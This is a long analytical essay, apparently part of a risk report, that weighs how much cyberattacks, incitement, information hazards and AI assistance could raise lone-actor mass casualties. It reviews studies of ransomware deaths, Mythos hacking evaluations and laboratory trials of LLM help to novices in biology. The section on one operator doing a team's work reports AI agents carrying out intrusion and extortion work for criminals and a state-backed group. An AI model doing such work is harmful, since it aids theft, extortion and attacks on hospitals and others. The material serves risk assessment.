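Attacks that use information face much lower barriers than physical attacks, because writing a program or a message takes no laboratory or scarce material. But the harm they cause is usually not fatal.

### Attacks on hospital computers

Hospitals provide the best evidence that computer attacks kill. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays the attacker. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients already there when an attack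 began.

This result could have been different. Neprash told the podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that much American medical care doesn't make patients healthier, so losing some of it for a while might have done no harm.

An earlier working version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explains the method. It covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. The first group is sicker on average, because a long stay is more likely to overlap with any given date. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, and subtracted that difference from the one at attacked hospitals. In ordinary weeks, between three and four in every 100 of these patients died in hospital, and an attack added about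 one more death per 100.

The estimate is uncertain. The working version put the increase at 21 or 36 per cent, depending on which hospitals served as the comparison, and the lower figure was only marginally significant. It also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died may have been too ill to live more than a few weeks anyway.

According to the trade publication SecureWorld (2024), 74 ransomware attacks killed an estimated 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or less than one patient per attack. The estimate leaves out younger patients, but even three times as many deaths would be fewer than three per attack.

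Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one patient died unexpectedly and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. SecureWorld lists two earlier cases. A patient in Düsseldorf died in 2020 after an ambulance had to go to another city, but German prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused the death. A baby in Alabama also died, and the mother sued the hospital, which denied responsibility and later settled.

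The toll stays low partly because attacked hospitals recover and nearby hospitals take in their patients. The number of patients at an attacked hospital fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and returned to normal within three weeks. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a study of a month-long attack on four hospitals, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients and longer waits. McGlave and colleagues also found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, but they found no increase in deaths there. Such disruption is still common. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

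If an attack adds roughly one death for every 100 patients already in hospital, it would have to affect 10,000 such patients to cause 100 deaths and ten million to cause 100,000. Ten million is about ten times the number of hospital beds in the United States. This calculation assumes that the effect per patient would stay the same in a much larger attack, which nobody has observed.

The evidence also comes from criminals who want money, and their behaviour is a poor guide to what somebody who wanted to kill would do. Tradeoffs describes a 2020 attack that forced a clinic to cancel about 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments. The attacker demanded $1.5 million and settled for $435,000 two days later, and the clinic got its files back.

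### Programs that spread further than their authors intended

Some malicious software copies itself from one computer to another. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself far more often than he had expected. It overloaded about 6,000 machines, commonly estimated to be a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2000 a program by Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, reached tens of millions of computers within days. He said 20 years later that he had only wanted to steal passwords to get online without paying. In 2004 a program by Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, delayed flights and forced British coastguards to go back to paper maps.

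These cases show that one person with little money can cause harm that spreads by itself around the world, even unintentionally. None of them led to a confirmed death. Unlike a biological virus, which can kill the person it infects, a program can kill only people who depend on the infected machine and have no substitute for it. Software companies can also send out a repair almost as fast as the program spreads.

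The WannaCry cyberattack, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, spread around the world in 2017 and reached hospitals. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* that infected English hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients but had no increase in deaths. They cautioned that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

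A few computer attacks have damaged machinery or cut off electricity, including the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant and the blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Investigators attribute these attacks to states, which had the time and staff to study a particular target. The attacks caused no confirmed deaths.

### One operator doing the work of a team

One person could harm many strangers through computers before AI tools arrived. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019) describes a man in California who used malicious software to spy on women and teenage girls and blackmail them. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. According to the essay, he might have escaped punishment if he had lived in a country unable or unwilling to pursue him.

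AI agents can now do work that used to require accomplices. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The agent did much of the technical work and helped set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not lock it, so the victims could keep working. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skills who had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. Amazon's analysts thought this would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team.

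Organised groups also benefit from AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the group succeeded against only a few targets, and Claude's output sometimes included false findings.

These reports are good evidence that a lone operator can now attack more organisations at once. Kevin Kelly's argument that large plots fail because they need many helpers is therefore becoming weaker for computer crime. The reports are weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, since each company sees only what it detects. The crimes they describe are theft and spying, which so far have led to more victims but not more deaths.

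### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it was a leap in hacking ability. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence for the claimed leap. It considered finding flaws in software separately from writing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw.

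Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index for exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good.

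The tests most relevant to lone actors require a model to complete a whole attack, because a model that can do this reduces the skill its operator needs. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

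A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. However, one quiet month is weak evidence because few people could use the model during it. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

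None of this measures deaths. If a model had doubled the number of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021, and the extra attacks had been as deadly as the real ones, about seven to 11 more Medicare patients would have died each year. That is a serious harm, but even a decade of these deaths would fall in the lowest casualty band.

### A $6.3 billion theft without a death

Financial losses can grow much faster than death tolls. In late October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and nobody reported a death. The loss was over six times the $1 billion damage figure in the two American AI laws. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the company closed for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves, and that about $3 billion had been frozen by early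 November.

The theft is also poor evidence about lone actors, because the FBI blamed a North Korean state group called TraderTraitor. Greig cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which attributes almost 90 per cent of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, and an analyst who says that TraderTraitor quickly passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers. Whoever was moving the money made about 40,000 transactions and switched to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The co-founder of the firm Elliptic thought they were using ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent.

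Stolen money can still contribute to deaths later. Greig cites Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director, who said the unrecovered half matters because North Korea uses such money to fund its weapons of mass destruction. But that route to mass casualties depends on a state's weapons programme.

### False and inciting messages

A false message can kill when somebody with a weapon believes it. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles made a hoax emergency call about a house in Kansas, and a police officer shot and killed an innocent man who came to the door. Two weeks later an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. More than a million people could have panicked, but there were no confirmed deaths. The number of people who receive a false message is therefore a poor guide to how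 many will die.

Incitement is meant to make the recipients themselves violent. Suppose a message reaches ten million people, one in a million of them attacks somebody because of it, and each attack kills one person. The message then causes ten deaths. Causing 100,000 deaths would require 10,000 times as many attackers, or attackers who can each kill far more people.

The best-known attempt to measure such an effect concerns Rwanda, where Hutu extremists led the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in 1994. A radio station called RTLM encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people courts later prosecuted for taking part in villages with good reception and in nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per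 cent of the total. Much of the effect on militia violence came from people in villages with good reception influencing neighbouring villages.

Comparing villages whose radio reception differs because of hills avoids most of the problems of simply comparing listeners with non-listeners. People who own radios may be richer or more interested in politics than their neighbours, and a station may aim its signal at places where it already has supporters. Violence can also lead to inflammatory messages, as well as result from them. The comparison works only if villages with good and poor reception are otherwise alike. A village behind a hill may be harder for militias to reach, so a researcher has to allow for roads and terrain.

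The political scientist Scott Straus was more sceptical in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), which compared the timing of broadcasts and killings and used interviews with convicted perpetrators. He concluded that radio alone could not explain when most of the violence began or why most people joined in. Perpetrators more often described being pressured in person. The two results are compatible, because a 10 per cent effect leaves 90 per cent to other causes.

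Even the 10 per cent was the work of many people. RTLM had a staff, transmitters and powerful backers, and soldiers, militias and local officials organised the killing. Without those organisers, listeners would have had no one to lead them and good reason to expect arrest if they took part.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts on a far-right party's Facebook page, attacks increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link weakened during Facebook or local internet outages, which suggests that the posts contributed to the attacks and that the pattern wasn't only due to those towns reacting more strongly to the news. The study is evidence that online messages can increase violence, but most of the attacks killed no one, so it is not evidence that such messages can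 cause mass casualties.

AI makes convincing messages much easier to produce. That would matter most if a shortage of such messages had been limiting violence, but in Rwanda organisation and impunity were scarcer than messages.

### Dangerous knowledge

Publishing dangerous knowledge could cause more deaths than any other informational route, because the harm that follows is physical. Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several kinds. Detailed data can help somebody carry out a harmful act. A bare idea can be enough if a capable person only needs to know that something is possible. Public worry can also be a hazard if it draws attackers' attention to one of many ideas they already knew.

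Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths caused by published knowledge, because an attacker may have read a publication without needing it, and the harm may come decades later. Publishing a secret can also matter less than people feared. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. No private person is known to have built such a bomb since, which fits the evidence that fissile material and industrial skill are stronger barriers than secrecy.

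### The unilateralist's curse

The magazine's staff meant well, and so do most people who publish risky findings. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that good intentions are not enough, because when any one of several people can release something, the person with the most optimistic view of it decides for everybody. The chance that at least one of them is badly mistaken grows with the number of people.

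The working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a model. Suppose that releasing a finding would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each person estimates that value with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the finding if the estimate is above zero. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the release would do good. If the errors are independent, the at-least-one formula gives the chance that someone releases the finding. The last column shows the result if the same people decided by majority vote.

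| People who have the finding | Chance of release if each decides alone | Chance of release by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 3 | 40 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 5 | 58 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 11 | 85 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 21 | 97 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

A release would lead to deaths only if someone used what was released to cause harm. Suppose a release raised the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from 1,000 to 100,000, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 9.5 per cent. If five people, none of whom wanted to hurt anyone, each decided alone whether to release it, the 58 per cent chance of release would add about 5.4 percentage points to the expected yearly risk.

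Real errors are rarely independent. Five scientists with the same training may all overlook the same danger. If they do, adding more of them raises the chance of release by less than the table suggests, and a vote gives less protection.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence, although sometimes the evidence is what they should not spread. They can leave the decision to an institution, such as the scientific journals that have screened papers for potential misuse. Someone who can't consult the others can ask why none of them has published, and treat their silence as a sign that they saw a problem.

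In the model, this means requiring a higher estimate before acting. If the value of a finding is as likely to be positive as negative, the best threshold for four people is about 1 instead of zero. The chance that they release the harmful finding then falls from 50 to 9 per cent, but the chance that they release an equally beneficial one also falls, from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

Critics consider that loss too great in practice. As its title indicates, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without everyone's consent. Whistleblowers do this, and so do scientists who publish a correct result that their colleagues dislike. The model does not settle the matter, because it doesn't include a group's shared bias towards silence. The answer depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their number. If 99 disputed releases each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth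 does 1,000 units of harm, the net loss is 901 units, even though the unilateralists were right 99 times.

The curse also works in reverse when one person can block something that needs everyone's agreement. One overcautious laboratory could withhold data that others need to develop a treatment, and people would die without that treatment.

AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether to publish a powerful model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He takes them to believe that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them. Anthropic could restrict its own model, but that would protect nobody once any other developer published the weights of an equally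 capable one.

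## How much AI systems help a novice or an expert

In 2024 RAND asked small groups to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI ran a similar written test of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and measured gains small enough to be due to chance.

Neither study involved laboratory work, and both used models much weaker than today's. Researchers have since tested novices with newer models, twice in laboratories with harmless tasks and once on computers. The results seem to conflict, because AI helped a great deal with the computer tasks and much less, if at all, in the laboratory.

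### A trial with 153 novices

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory experiment on how much large language models (LLMs) help novices in biology. It recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant skills (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so they probably knew more than the average person.

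Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have AI systems as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught them anything except safety and the use of AI, and they received goals without instructions for reaching them. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

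The study had five tasks, and the researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The table gives each result as a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

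| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The single task with the clearest difference | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent | 1.25 |
| The same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
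| Estimate for all three core tasks, pooling all the data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. It did better on four of the five single tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in the third row was significant, but it was one of many comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

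Counting only finished tasks misses partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, though it did not help more of them finish within eight weeks. Some of them might have finished with more time, but the trial could not test that.

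A statistical model that pools all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people, estimates a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less weight than a measure fixed in advance, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. The estimated gain for the whole core sequence is no larger than for a typical task, so there is no sign in the data that small gains on each task multiplied into a big one.

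### Why the trial cannot settle whether AI helped

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two people can change the result. If two more people in the AI group and one fewer in the other group had finished, the AI group's completion rate would have been 48 per cent higher than the other group's, instead of 21 per cent lower (a risk ratio of 1.48 instead of 0.79).

The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could be anywhere from 1.6 to 17 per cent. The trial is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chances of success, making no difference, or more than doubling them.

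Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were harder than pilot tests and outside forecasters had suggested. At the success rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

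The result rules out very large effects for the models and tasks in the trial. Even at the top of the interval, more than four in five novices with AI would have failed. Chatbots in mid-2025 could not turn most untrained people into competent laboratory workers within two months.

It is harder to say what the trial implies about an attacker, because some of its conditions made the work easier than a real project and others made it harder, and nobody knows which matter more. The participants had a ready-made laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, were paid by the hour, and had only about 156 hours, while someone with a strong motive might work much longer.

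In the internet-only group, five of the 76 people finished the core tasks without AI or a teacher, and more than half passed one task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. This supports the view that people can learn some practical skills without a mentor. But the other 71 did not finish the core tasks, so learning some of the skills does not guarantee that a person can complete a whole sequence.

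### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the other laboratory experiment, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried a three-day procedure. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

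This threefold gap could be due to chance, since a gap at least as large in AI's favour would appear in about one such experiment in four even if AI made no difference. The ratio also fell when those who had failed tried again after some advice from an expert. One more person in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without, although the paper gives the second total as three.

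The pilot is more useful for the two problems the researchers saw, which a written test of the model's knowledge would have missed. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used sound and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The later text version did not do this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

The Los Alamos team concluded that such studies should describe in detail how people use AI instead of aiming for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary so much. Detailed observation can show why someone got stuck, but not how often AI makes the difference between failure and success, which we need to know to estimate risk. Measuring that requires either more participants or tasks that more of them can finish.

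### Large gains on computer-based tasks

The gains were much clearer on computer-based ("in silico") tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Some participants had several AI models, while others had only the internet. They could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems.

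AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the whole interval is well above that, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

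Novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four tests that had specialists' scores. On one of these, a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while specialists scored 22.2 per cent. But the specialists could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. This shows that a novice with AI can give better answers than a hurried specialist without it, but not that the novice understands the subject as well as the specialist does.

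The AI models often did better alone than novices with their help. On one test, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using AI scored 25.3 per cent. Novices apparently ignored good answers or asked in ways that produced worse ones. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, on which novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent.

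Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for those without it. AI therefore improved their judgement a little, but this is still good evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a novice cannot tell when the advice is wrong. A mistake made with confidence can waste days of laboratory work.

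The study has two weaknesses. Ten people answered most of the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, while the other 47 usually did one coding problem each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. These problems could change the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to have produced all of it.

### How both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to separate problems, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed a whole sequence of physical work. Both studies used models of the same generation, so better AI in one study does not explain their conflicting results.

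In a long project, people without AI also have time to catch up. Someone who cannot answer a question today may find the answer in a textbook or video by next week. In an invented example, 50 per cent of people with only the internet have a sound plan after eight weeks, compared with 60 per cent of people with AI, and 12 per cent of those with a sound plan in either group can carry it out. Then 6 per cent of the first group and 7.2 per cent of the second would finish. Even if AI had given the second group a huge advantage on the first day, a trial of 153 people would almost certainly not detect the remaining difference of 1.2 percentage points.

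One of the eight tests gives some support to the idea that AI helped novices on the other tests largely by letting them find information quickly. In that test, everybody received the most important published source before starting, and the novices with AI scored 53.4 per cent while those without it scored 58.2 per cent, which is not a meaningful difference. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help.

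Text also conveys some parts of physical work badly. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show people what to do with their hands. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants did not know how to get the most out of the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis. But the heaviest AI users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. If lack of practice was the main problem, they should have done better, unless the people who struggled most also asked most often.

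### Mistakes by the AI

A simpler explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked at one task in which participants had to make choices on a computer before starting the physical work. A model should be good at this part, since it takes no manual skill.

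Fewer people in the AI group knew what to do than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 77 people appeared to have made the right choice but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 knew what to do but lacked the skill. The notebooks show that many people had requested several options, including the right one. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong option and another four used a wrong method, which left 29 people whose physical work could have succeeded.

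| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People in the AI group who could have succeeded at the physical work | 56 | 29 |
| People who did succeed | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the physical work | 21 per cent | 41 per cent |

Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle on this task than it had seemed, and bad planning was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the bad planning to incorrect advice, which the models often gave. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices often don't know how to word their questions.

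If all 60 people who requested materials had received perfect advice, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because those who chose correctly despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest and may also have been better with their hands. This task was also only one part of the main measure, and only four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks.

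The reanalysis explains part of the poor result, but it does not show that novices with 2026 models would do well. A model that now answers an old question correctly has only passed a written test, and earlier written tests overstated the effect. SecureBio's scientists have also argued publicly that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so they have a position to defend. Even so, their count of what people used is more informative than the original count of what people requested. In November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

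### Is help to experts more dangerous?

Most of this work is about novices, but some researchers think experts matter more. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and carry out the physical work, and so avoids the misplaced trust, bad prompts and poor practical skills that may be the main limits on AI's usefulness. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

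Limited evidence suggests that AI systems help experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to the company's model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic found that people with doctorates scored almost twice as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

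Anthropic ran another trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's results, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for a version of the model working as an agent. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, which is well below the 6.6 made by those using an older model but still enough to make a plan bad.

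AI can mislead experts too. In 2025, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists to assess a danger outside their own specialism. Those using AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because they believed false statements by the models. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that expertise protects people mainly in the field they know.

AI can also contribute to skilled work directly. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes proposed by GPT-5 made one laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. An expert can use such an improvement at once, but a novice may not be able to perform the procedure at all. The improvement would hardly affect the chance of finishing a project unless that procedure was what held the project back.

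Some people worry more about novices because they far outnumber experts and because, Amodei argues, experts are less likely to want to do harm. Both sides can be right about the people they describe. Whether helping novices or helping experts adds more risk depends on how many of each try to cause mass casualties and how likely they are to succeed without AI. The figures below are invented.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Expected successes a year without AI | Expected successes if AI doubles the chance |
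|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Experts | 2 | 1 in 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, it would add four times as much risk among the two experts as among the thousand novices. To add the same risk among the novices, it would have to make them five times as likely to succeed. Relative uplift alone is therefore a poor guide, because a large multiple of a tiny chance can still be tiny. But if a future model raised each novice's chance to 1 in 1,000, the novices would account for one expected success a year, and the experts would add little to the total.

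Novices with AI are mostly a concern because they might copy something that specialists can already do, while experts with AI might create something new. Something new could do much more harm in a single case, but creating it may also require a team and a great deal of money, which would put it beyond a lone actor.

There is some evidence that skilled people use AI for dangerous work. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research, according to Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. The headline refers to building weapons, but much legitimate science is also potentially dangerous. State-backed groups are also not lone actors. The disclosure is better evidence of who seeks AI's help than of how much that help achieved.

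A laboratory trial with experts would do more to settle the dispute than further written tests. A researcher on the 153-person trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says this is difficult because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs stricter oversight. The researcher wants pilot studies to start now.

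### Conclusions about the newest models

When AI developers release a major model, they publish a report on how they tested it, called a system card. In Anthropic's cards, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

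In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

The current models are Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same model, but Fable, the publicly available version, has strong safeguards for biology and computer security. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

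That decision drew on an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The equivalent estimate for an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

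These time savings are large, but they are estimates by graders and users, not measurements against people who worked without AI. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. An expert may be able to supply that judgement, but a novice who relies on the model for everything would have nobody to correct it.

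Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would have changed its conclusion. He doubts that such testing would detect a sudden improvement in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the conclusion depends heavily on tests with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with people are closer to real use, but slow and usually small.

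OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also assesses biological capability at two levels, called High and Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the newer tests. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. These tests measure what the model can do, so they would miss the difficulties novices had in using the models of 2025. The tests become more relevant as agents take over work people used to do.

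SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an outside evaluation of several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model "highly capable" but not "a distinct step change" from its predecessors. Those predecessors are also recent, so several modest improvements could still add up to a big difference from the models that Hong and colleagues tested in 2025.

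For a lone actor, the CB-1 judgement matters most, and Anthropic has already decided that its models can give that kind of help. This does not contradict the 153-person trial, which tested models that are now more than a year old and whose interval includes a sizeable benefit. But the judgement that a model could meaningfully help someone is not an estimate of how many more people would succeed, and there is no published number from a laboratory for the newest models.

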